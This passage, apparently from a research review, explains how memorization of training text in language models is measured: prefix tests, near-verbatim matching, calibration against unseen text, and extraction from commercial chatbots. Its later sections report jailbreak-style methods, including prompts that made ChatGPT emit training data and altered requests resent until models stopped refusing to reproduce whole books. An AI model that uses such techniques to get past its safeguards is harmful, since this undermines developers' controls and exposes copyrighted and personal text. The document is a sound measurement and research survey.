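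Prefix length can have a very large effect on the result for a single book. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tried prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. The standard 50-token test would therefore have missed most of the memorized text in the novel.

Longer prefixes evidently uncover text the model has already memorized. The researchers checked whether 800 tokens of a novel simply make the next 50 easy to guess, using books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the model. For one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they could extract only the copyright notice and some popular quotations at any prefix length. No other passage, out of about 62,000, had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵. The gains for the training books also levelled off as the prefix grew. Junot Díaz's *This Is How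 You Lose Her*, with coverage of about 1% at 50 tokens, showed little memorization at any length.

Longer prefixes take more computing time. On the hardware used, a single book took about 1.5 hours with 50-token prefixes and 13 hours with 800-token prefixes, so the researchers tried the longer prefixes on only a few books.

Prefix length can also change a comparison between models. Satvaty and colleagues used 50,000 random passages of web text, with 32-token suffixes and a very low threshold of about one in nine million. They tested each prefix alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. The table shows how many passages passed in at least one of these conditions:

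| Prefix length | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 318 | 131 | 69 |
| 64 tokens | 593 | 390 | 321 |
| 128 tokens | 858 | 645 | 617 |

With a 32-token prefix, Llama appears to have memorized almost five times as many passages as Falcon. With a 128-token prefix, the ratio is only 1.4. Some of these passages may be predictable web boilerplate because the threshold is so low, but comparing the two models at a single prefix length would still be misleading.

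A longer prefix raises the extraction rate less for short, common suffixes. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports a smaller increase for four-token names than for 50-token passages, probably because a model needs little context to produce "United States of America".

Carlini and colleagues concluded that a company could reduce extraction by limiting the length of prompts, at least until someone found a stronger attack. Companies instead began accepting longer prompts. In 2023 Anthropic advertised a version of its chatbot Claude that accepted 100,000 tokens, using the full text of *The Great Gatsby* as its example. Carlini and colleagues also concluded that an auditor probably has to prompt with long pieces of training data to find everything, which still seems right given the result for *Beloved*.

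### Small changes to the prompt

A longer prefix raises the overall extraction rate, but it misses some passages that a shorter one extracts. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) uses the term "churn" for this effect, where a weaker method extracts some passages that a stronger one doesn't. The paper also measures how much an attacker could gain by combining methods.

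They took 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models and cut each in the middle. The standard prompt was the 50 tokens before the cut, and the target was the 50 tokens after it. They then varied the prompt length (up to 500 tokens), the model size (1 to 12 billion parameters), and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a particular point in training). A passage counted as extracted if at least one combination of these settings produced the target word for word. They found similar patterns in the OLMo models.

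Small changes to the prompt increased the total number of passages extracted by over 20%. Combining prompt lengths, for example, gave a higher rate than using the 500-token prompt alone. Randomly deleting or masking tokens in the prompt sharply lowered the rate, but still extracted a few passages that the intact prompt had missed. Pythia 6.9B also produced a substantial number of passages that the larger Pythia 12B did not. Combining checkpoints had the largest single effect, raising the rate by up to 1.5 times. Varying two of these factors at once gave two to three times the rate of the standard test, and varying all three raised it further, though each added factor gave a smaller gain.

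They also tested 2,000 pieces of personal information from the training data. When prompted with the text that preceded each piece, the best single model produced 22.2% of them within 100 tokens. Five model sizes together produced 31.0%, and several checkpoints together 33.1%.

Part of this gain comes from trying more often. A combined rate can never be lower than the best rate it includes, and ten prompts give the model ten chances instead of the standard test's one. More and colleagues partly address this by comparing strategies at equal total compute, and they find that a mixture of less compute-intensive models and prompts can beat the most compute-intensive one. But their comparison leaves out repeated sampling from one model with one prompt, so it isn't clear how much the variety contributes. Lucky guesses are also a greater concern for a short personal detail than for 50 tokens of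 text.

Their attacker is also less realistic than the title suggests. They assume the attacker can compare each output with the true continuation, but a thief usually can't do this, though an auditor can. Few companies publish checkpoints, and successive commercial models, unlike Pythia's checkpoints, aren't trained on exactly the same data in the same order. The combined rate is best read as an estimate of how much a single test misses.

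The experiment by Satvaty and colleagues suggests why some passages are extracted with one prompt but not another. They placed a document before each prefix, as many commercial systems do with documents they look up to help answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation). Most passages that passed the threshold did so whether the document was related, unrelated or absent. Adding a document more often moved a passage below the threshold than above it, but some passages passed only when a document was present. Nearly all of these changes involved passages already close to the threshold, and passages far from it almost never switched.

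Much of the churn in the Pythia experiments is probably similar. A slight shift in probability can change whether a borderline passage is extracted, but the model still produces a strongly memorized one. A single prompt is therefore fairly reliable for finding strongly memorized passages, but if it fails on a borderline passage, that is weak evidence that the passage can't be extracted.

The surrounding text also matters less when the prefix is longer. With a 32-token prefix, Llama 3 8B typically gave the true suffix about 3.5 times less probability after a related document than after an unrelated one. With 128 tokens, the typical difference was about 4%.

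### A few words of the original

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues got their near-complete copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first line, which someone who doesn't own the book may still know. Their software used beam search to add 50 tokens at a time and fed up to 3,000 tokens of the model's own output back to it, so the opening words soon dropped out of the prompt. Because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, the software also inserted the next chapter heading.

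The copy scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Unlike the 50-token test, this method shows what a determined person could extract without already having the text. But it only works on an extremely well memorized book, and Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues describe it as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

### Ordinary requests

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied how much existing text models reproduce for ordinary users. The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as travel articles, satire, tutorials, book reviews and letters of recommendation. They gave these prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

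The study had no target passage to look for, so it searched ten terabytes of web text for every part of each answer. Its main measure is the overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters found word for word on the web. It subtracted any overlap with the prompt, so that repeating a quotation the user had supplied did not count.

The average overlap rate was about 7% for Google's Gemini models and just over 15% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Two public collections of real conversations gave similar rates. But 50 characters is only about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" from Llama 3.1 8B. Others were more distinctive and appeared on only a handful of web pages.

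Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% one of 1,000. The standard prefix test requires a match of 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, so fewer than 2.5% of the answers would meet it. The longest matches were often computer code, such as the 1,024 characters that Claude 3 Haiku reproduced in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Claude 3 Opus also reproduced 1,170 characters of Wikipedia's article on black holes.

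Two comparisons help separate memorization from common phrasing. Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memorization explains some of the overlap, but roughly half would probably have occurred anyway. They also collected human writing that was too recent to be in the web text. The median human text had no 50-character match, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%.

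The human average for film reviews was over 7%, similar to the models' average. The researchers checked the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 122 were copies of earlier reviews. People copied less often than the models did, but some copied entire reviews, which raised the human average.

The web collection ended in March 2022 and contained no private data, so the search missed any copying from newer or private sources, and the rates understate total copying. The rates also include the stock phrases, which makes them too high as a measure of memorization. The models date from 2024, and current ones may copy more or less.

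Telling the models not to reproduce existing text lowered the average overlap rate from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred. A company's hidden instructions can therefore change the rate its users experience, and a test of the model without those instructions won't capture that effect.

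The type of request mattered at least as much. Requests for factual explanation produced three to ten times as much overlap as requests for creative writing. Overlap averaged over 27% for encyclopedia articles, while half of the stories written from Reddit prompts had no 50-character match. The published averages weight all 15 tasks equally, but real users don't divide their requests evenly. A service that people use mainly to look things up would have a higher rate than one they use for fiction, even if both ran the same model.

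## Matching rules and comparison with unseen text

The required match length greatly affected the measured extraction rate in the study of ordinary requests, and prefix tests are just as sensitive to it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the 50-token prefixes of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases and the next 50 tokens in 0.74%. This tenfold difference is larger than the roughly sixfold effect of a longer prefix on *Beloved*.

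### How long a match should be

A short match is easier to produce from memory, but also by ordinary prediction. To measure how often prediction alone produces a match, the researchers ran the same test on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended.

| Suffix length | Match rate, training text | False-positive rate, from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
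| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the matches at 10 tokens and almost none at 50. The 0.04% comes from a single match in 5,000 passages, with one added to both counts (2 in 5,001). The 2024 entry that matched contained older text that was probably in the training data, so even this match is poor evidence of ordinary prediction.

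The gap in completion rates between training text and unseen text is widest for three-token matches, at about 10 percentage points. But the model also completes about 22% of the unseen passages at that length, so a match is weak evidence about any one passage. Some published rates nevertheless count matches as short as five words.

### Exact and near-verbatim matches

Under an exact rule, a 50-token copy that differs by one comma is a failure. A near-verbatim rule allows a stated number of differences, and the tester must decide how to count them. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance, the most common edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

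Suppose the original is "the old man walked slowly home", the model produces "the old man then walked slowly", and each word is one token. The Hamming distance is 3, because the last three positions differ. The Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting "then" and adding "home" restores the original. In a 50-token passage, one extra word near the start could produce a Hamming distance above 40 while the Levenshtein distance stayed at 2.

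In their March 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues allowed a Levenshtein distance of up to five tokens in 50. These are the rates for OLMo 2 32B on a different sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, including the two exact-match rates given earlier:

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

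The highest rate is more than four times the lowest, even though the model and prefixes are the same throughout. For greedy decoding, allowing five edits raised the rate slightly more than switching to probabilities did.

The effect can be larger for books. In Llama 2 70B, 4,324 passages of *The Great Gatsby* met the 0.001 threshold when near-verbatim copies counted, but 1,606 of them failed it under the exact rule. Many of the differences were trivial. For one passage, the model had a 78% probability of producing a version with a space added after a dash ("money— that" instead of "money—that"). An exact test would not count this version as a copy, though almost any reader would.

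The right tolerance depends on the purpose of the test. Five changed tokens in a paragraph of a novel hardly matter to a publisher, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. A tester can avoid choosing by publishing both exact and approximate rates, as the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does when comparing Google's Gemma and Gemini models. But some of the older models have only an exact rate, so the approximate rates can't be used to compare the whole series.

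### Searching for near-verbatim copies

Computing the probability of one exact suffix takes a single pass through the model. The near-verbatim probability sums the probabilities of every version of the suffix within the allowed distance, and there are far too many to compute one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions with at most two substitutions.

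Sampling can estimate the sum, but a reliable estimate of a combined probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper and colleagues instead use a method they call decoding-constrained beam search. It works as follows:

1. The software starts from the prefix and keeps up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. For each one, the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The software keeps the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, as in top-k sampling. This gives up to 800 longer continuations.
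3. The software keeps the 20 with the highest total probability and repeats the process for each further token.
4. At the 50th token, it keeps all 800, discards those more than five edits from the original, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound because the software may have dropped some near-verbatim versions. The bound is often useful for memorized text, since a probable continuation has to stay near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step, and the search covers that part of the ranking. In a check on one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

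The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, or roughly 20 times as much as greedy decoding. A variant uses less by dropping a partial continuation as soon as it can no longer end within five edits of the original.

Llama 1 13B reproduces the *Gatsby* passage exactly about once in seven attempts, but the search gave a near-verbatim probability of at least 72%. Someone sampling from that prefix would get a recognisable copy most of the time. Nearly half the passages that met the threshold in OLMo 2 7B had an exact probability of zero under top-k sampling, so measuring only exact matches would miss their risk completely.

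### Why a match needs a comparison

A model can also produce a long match for reasons other than memorization. With the "repeat after me" prompt, for instance, only the equally high rate on unseen text showed that the model was copying from the prompt.

The first major paper on extraction from large language models, published in 2021, noted this problem and avoided it by using only short prompts. But short prompts don't eliminate the problem, because a model can continue "I love you. I love you." or a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 whether or not that exact text was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues also used a prompt optimized by a program to get Llama 2 13B to produce a sentence that a basketball player first spoke years after the model was trained.

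Many apparent cases of memorization are text that is easy to complete. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequences that models seemed to have memorized after seeing them only once. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other texts, 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined common phrases.

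*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that stronger extraction attacks tend to have higher false-positive rates. At the same false-positive rate, some methods that required a lot of computation extracted less than simple ones. A tester who adds prompts or loosens the matching rule should therefore check how much the rate on unseen text also rises.

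### Setting a threshold from unseen text

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing training passages with matched controls, which are passages that resemble them in source, format and length but were not in the training data. The tester runs the same extraction procedure on both sets and claims memorization only for training passages that score higher than almost all of the controls.

They make this precise with a conformal test, a standard statistical method based on ranks. If N is the number of controls and s is the passage under test, its conformal p-value is

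p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the passage itself. If the model had never seen the passage, and the tester had chosen it in the same way as the controls, the passage's score would be equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. Such a passage therefore has at most a 10% chance of a p-value of 0.10 or less.

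Suppose a tester has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. The three highest generation probabilities among the controls are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.0001. If a training passage has a probability of 0.01, only one control scores higher, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10 and the tester claims memorization. If the passage has a probability of 0.003, two controls score higher, so the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15 and the tester makes no claim. A passage therefore has to score above the second-highest control, 0.005, for the tester to claim memorization.

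Now suppose that 23 out of 100 training passages exceed 0.005. The calibrated memorization rate is the rate on training text minus the false-positive rate:

calibrated rate = 23% − 10% = 13%

The tester can't say which of the 23 passages would have passed without memorization. The 13% is an estimate for the whole group, and it is conservative because the model may also have memorized passages that score below the threshold.

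The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the tester can guarantee is 1/20, or 5%. A guarantee of 0.1% takes at least 999 controls.

### What calibration changes

With 5,000 Wikipedia controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. These are the results for OLMo 2 32B, with top-k sampling at k = 40:

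| Suffix length | Threshold | Calibrated memorization rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

After calibration, 50-token suffixes reveal more memorization than 10-token suffixes, even though the greedy rate was much higher for the 10-token suffixes (7.54% against 0.74%). Unseen text contains many 10-token stock phrases that a model can predict almost perfectly, so a training passage of that length stands out only if the model predicts it with near certainty. Few unseen passages stay predictable for 50 tokens, so the per-token threshold is lower at that length, with a geometric mean of about 79% compared with 99.5% for 10 tokens.

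The calibrated rate still depends on the false-positive rate the tester accepts, and so can a comparison between models. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, OLMo 2 13B and 32B both had a calibrated rate of 3.7% when the false-positive rate was about 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the calibrated rate was 23.2% for the 32B model and 19.8% for the 13B model.

The controls also have to be free of training text. Twelve of the 5,000 control passages from 2024 turned out to contain older material. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control, removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

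The guarantee of 0.1% is an average over all the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. For a particular set of 5,000 controls, the actual false-positive rate will usually be between 0.03% and 0.20%. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who tests 5,000 passages that the model has never seen should expect about five false claims.

### Whole books

The conformal test needs a random sample, so it doesn't suit an author who wants to know about one particular book. For this case, Cooper and colleagues compare the book with a later one by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They score every overlapping 50-token passage in each book. They then round the highest score in the later book up to the next power of ten and use that as the threshold for the earlier one.

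Before setting the threshold, they remove passages that the later book quotes from older sources. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had almost certainly seen. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Later book | Threshold | Coverage at the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
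|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | one passage | – |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is high for a 50-token passage, since it requires an average of about 38% per token. No 50-token passage of Dan Brown's own new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded 10⁻²¹, while more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* lies inside passages that did. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* is a useful check because it was also in the training data, yet the method found almost nothing in it.

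These thresholds have no certified false-positive rate, because neither book is a random sample. Each threshold depends on the single highest-scoring passage in one control book, and a different control might have scored higher. This probably doesn't affect the main finding. The thresholds differ by a factor of a million between books, but *The Hunger Games* has 46.4% coverage even at 10⁻²², close to the strictest threshold in the table.

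### Memorized but not extractable

Much of this text is in the model but almost impossible to get out by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a new definition of extractable memorization. The passage must score above the threshold set by matched unseen text, and a fixed procedure must be able to produce it within a realistic number of queries with a stated high probability.

They use 100,000 queries and a 95% chance of success as an example, which requires a generation probability of about 0.00003 by the formula for repeated queries. The 12.3% coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* given earlier assumes this same budget, and it rises to 18.7% if near-verbatim matches count. Under the new definition, most of the 68.5% in the table is therefore memorized but not extractable.

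With no realistic limit on queries, near-verbatim coverage is 51.5%, lower than the 68.5% for exact matches, even though every exact copy also counts as near-verbatim. This is because the near-verbatim figures are lower bounds from beam search, which misses many very improbable passages that the exact-match calculation includes.

The definition allows procedures other than sampling if they take a similar amount of computation. Beam search returned 800 continuations for each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. These contained exact copies of 10.4% of the book and near-verbatim copies of 17.1%. Some of these passages were too improbable to appear in 100,000 samples.

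However, the researchers found the copies by comparing all 800 continuations with the original. Someone without the book could not make that comparison and would probably take the most likely continuation, which gives 6.1% coverage for exact copies and 13.6% for near-verbatim ones. Even that coverage requires the correct 50-token prefix for each passage.

Whether a passage counts as extractable under the new definition depends on the query budget. The budget of 100,000 queries per passage is only an example, and it would need to be much smaller for a service that allows a customer 100 queries.

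### Can models complete text they have never seen?

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) appear to seriously challenge the preceding argument. They trained language models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token passages whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 150,000 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

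In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo 2 and got an even higher figure, 74.4%. If a model can complete about three quarters of such passages without having seen their exact wording, a successful completion might seem to prove little.

Near-duplicates mostly explain these completions. Liu and colleagues checked a small random sample of the passages that the new models still completed, and found near-copies of every one in the training data. When they also deleted any text that had five consecutive tokens in common with a passage, the share of passages that the new models completed fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a long, unpredictable passage that happened to match a real one.

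In a second experiment, they trained existing models further on up to 2,000 scrambled copies of a text. In one version, they randomly replaced about half the tokens in each copy, so no copy contained a long stretch of the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy word for word. It had never been trained on the intact post, but the scrambled copies together contained all of it.

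Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training passage should count as training text, so completing it is memorization and not a counterexample. They add that a problem with one extraction procedure doesn't discredit another that has proper controls. Both points seem right, but they are a weaker rebuttal than they appear, because Liu and colleagues mainly criticize using shared runs of tokens to decide whether a text was in the training data. Their own analysis also attributes the completions to near-duplicates and predictable patterns.

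A successful extraction is strong evidence that the training data contained the passage or something very close to it, but it doesn't identify the source. A model that reproduces a newspaper article may have learned it from the newspaper's website or from other sites that copied it. For the same reason, if a developer deletes one publisher's copies from the training data, the next model may still reproduce the articles.

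### When there is no good control

The two main problems with controls in a matched comparison bias the result in opposite directions. If the controls contain training text, the threshold is too high and the tester misses memorization. The threshold is too low, and the tester overstates memorization, when the controls are harder to predict than the tested text would be without memorization. Recently published controls can have either problem.

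For some works, no closely matched unseen text exists. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and there will never be a new one. Cooper and colleagues suggest using recent mysteries or a wide range of English prose instead, and describing the claim accordingly. A tester can then show that a model gives the Holmes stories much higher probabilities than it gives unseen modern fiction. Memorization is the obvious explanation for a difference of many orders of magnitude, but a small difference might only mean that Conan Doyle's prose is easier to predict.

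## Adversarial prompting of deployed models

Most experiments described so far used models with public weights, so the testers could compute generation probabilities directly. Users of a commercial chatbot see only the text it returns. Its developer has usually trained the model to refuse some requests, and the software around it may block answers that contain copyrighted text. Testers often try to get past these safeguards with adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, designed to make a model do what its developer trained it not to do.

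An extraction rate from such a product depends on the safeguards as well as on memorization. For one attempt at one passage,

P(tester sees the passage) = P(model complies) × P(model produces the passage, if it complies) × P(filter lets the passage through)

Suppose a model complies with 1% of requests and produces the passage 80% of the time when it complies, and a filter blocks half of those copies. A single attempt then succeeds 0.4% of the time. A model with no safeguards that generates the passage 0.4% of the time would have the same rate, even though it has memorized the passage far less well. The chance of extracting the passage also depends on the number of attempts, since 1,000 attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success with either model.

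### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed how much memorization chat training can hide. They prompted a range of models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and measured what share of the output tokens belonged to 50-token strings that appeared in the training data. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so for its models they searched nine terabytes of public web text. About 0.85% of the tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI had not trained for conversation, belonged to such strings. For ChatGPT, which then ran on the related GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 0.02%, the lowest of any model they tested.

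They then found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. Under this attack, it output training text about 150 times as often as it normally did, or roughly 3% of tokens. With $200 of queries, they collected over 10,000 different passages, including personal details of dozens of people. Changing one word in the prompt could change the yield more than a hundredfold. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

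The 0.02% therefore mostly reflected ChatGPT's chat training. The standard prefix test would also have been misleading. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced under attack and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, even though it had already output all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% of the same passages. A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing the model before chat training, but outsiders rarely have access to that version.

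Some earlier rates were instead low because testers could not check enough of the output. In a 2021 attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, researchers confirmed only about 600 memorized passages, or 0.00001% of the training data, because they had to look up each candidate on Google by hand. When Nasr and colleagues automated the check, they found that the same kind of attack extracted far more from comparable models. Even their automated check found only 70 copies of web text in a sample of 494 ChatGPT outputs, while a manual web search found 150.

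### Whole books from commercial models

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized well, so the sample does not represent books in general.

Their procedure has two phases. In the first, they cut the end off a book's opening sentence or two and ask the model to continue the text. The phase succeeds if one unbroken run of words in the answer matches at least 60% of the missing part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so software sent them randomly altered versions until one worked or 10,000 had failed. In the second phase, the software repeatedly asks the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until the model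 refuses or announces the end of the book, or until the software reaches a query limit.

To score the result, they find runs of words that match the book and join those separated by only a few differing words. They then discard any block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

This is a conservative measure. It requires well over twice the usual 50 tokens, counts each part of the book only once and can miss passages that come out in the wrong order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

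| Model | Altered requests needed in phase one | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost of phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |

Most of the experiments with other books extracted 10% or less of the book. The main exceptions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also produced at least 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the four models got through the first phase with Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* or with a control novel published in July 2025, after all their training cutoffs.

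The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 largely reflects when the model refused to continue. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of near-verbatim text, so the result does not show whether it had memorized the rest. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 might refuse a request and later comply with an identical one. They extracted more text when they restarted the procedure at every chapter and retried after refusals. But this procedure supplies the first sentence of each chapter and takes more effort, so its results are not comparable with those in the table.

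A low percentage can also represent a lot of copying if the book is long. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, but this amounts to about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1 reproduced from *Harry Potter*.

### Why the best result is not a ranking

Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from the table that GPT-4.1 is the safest model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most prone to copying. They used altered requests on only two of the four models, and such requests might have changed the results for the other two. They also tuned answer length and other settings separately for each model, partly to avoid its filters. Most of the published figures come from the single run that extracted the most text.

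For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers tried nine combinations of two settings on *Harry Potter*, and recall varied widely between them. The reported 76.8% is the highest of the nine results. They used the same combination for the other books, although a different combination extracted more from some of them.

The best of several results is usually well above the average. Suppose recall under a randomly chosen setting is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 80%. The average is 40%, but the best of nine settings averages 72%. If a tester reported the best of nine settings for one model and the only setting tried for another, the first would look much more prone to extraction even if the two were identical.

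The number of altered requests is also a noisy measure. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for *Harry Potter*. If every request had the same chance of success with both models, one model would still need at least 20 times as many as the other about 10% of the time. A single pair of counts is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models. All the books together give much stronger evidence, because GPT-4.1 almost always needed more requests, often 10 to 1,000 times as many.

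A maximum shows whether extraction is possible. One run with 95.8% recall shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized nearly the whole book and that its safeguards could fail. It does not show how often someone else would succeed, and the result can change when a company updates its product. Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app by the end of November 2025, though the procedure still worked on some of the tested systems in December.

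### How success grows with attempts

The number of attempts affects comparisons between attacks as much as comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the second generated only one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the gap between the two rates is little evidence of which method is better.

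Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak. Another study had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of a set of supposedly harmful requests on the first attempt, and that the best of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts each, raised this to 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each original request 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one compliant answer to 83% of them. The two studies used different graders, so these rates are not strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from trying 50 times.

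The rate after one attempt is not enough to predict the rate after many, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. If request i has a probability pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt, then

success rate after n attempts = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Two models can both comply with 20% of requests on the first attempt but have different rates after repeated attempts. If the first always complies with the same fifth of the requests and never with the rest, its rate stays at 20% however often the tester tries. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, its rate is almost 100% after 49 attempts.

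Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in the Llama 2 chat models. Raising the temperature left the single-attempt success rate at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The success rate after 49 attempts rose because many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one.

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 392 attempts for 98% of requests, even if the model never complies. This is almost never a problem when success means matching 100 words of a known book, but it is when the grader must judge whether an answer is harmful. For those judgements, a tester who allows many attempts needs a much more accurate grader than one who allows a single attempt.

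### Extrapolating from few attempts to many

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a large group of users will, so they sometimes extrapolate. Early results can rank models in the wrong order. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of several open models and counted the different memorized 50-token strings. Pythia 1.4B produced about 811,000 and GPT-Neo 6B about 591,000. With many more queries, Pythia began to repeat strings it had already produced, and GPT-Neo overtook it.

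They also tried to predict the eventual total from the first billion tokens with a Good–Turing estimator, which uses the frequencies of items seen so far to estimate how often new ones will appear. It predicted about 3.6 million strings for GPT-Neo 6B, but they had found over 30 million after generating 500 times as much text. The method underestimates when most strings are too rare to have appeared in the early sample.

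Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast something slightly different, namely how effective the most effective prompt will be when users send far more prompts than the developer tested. For each test prompt they estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even when no answer in the test shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score

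ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

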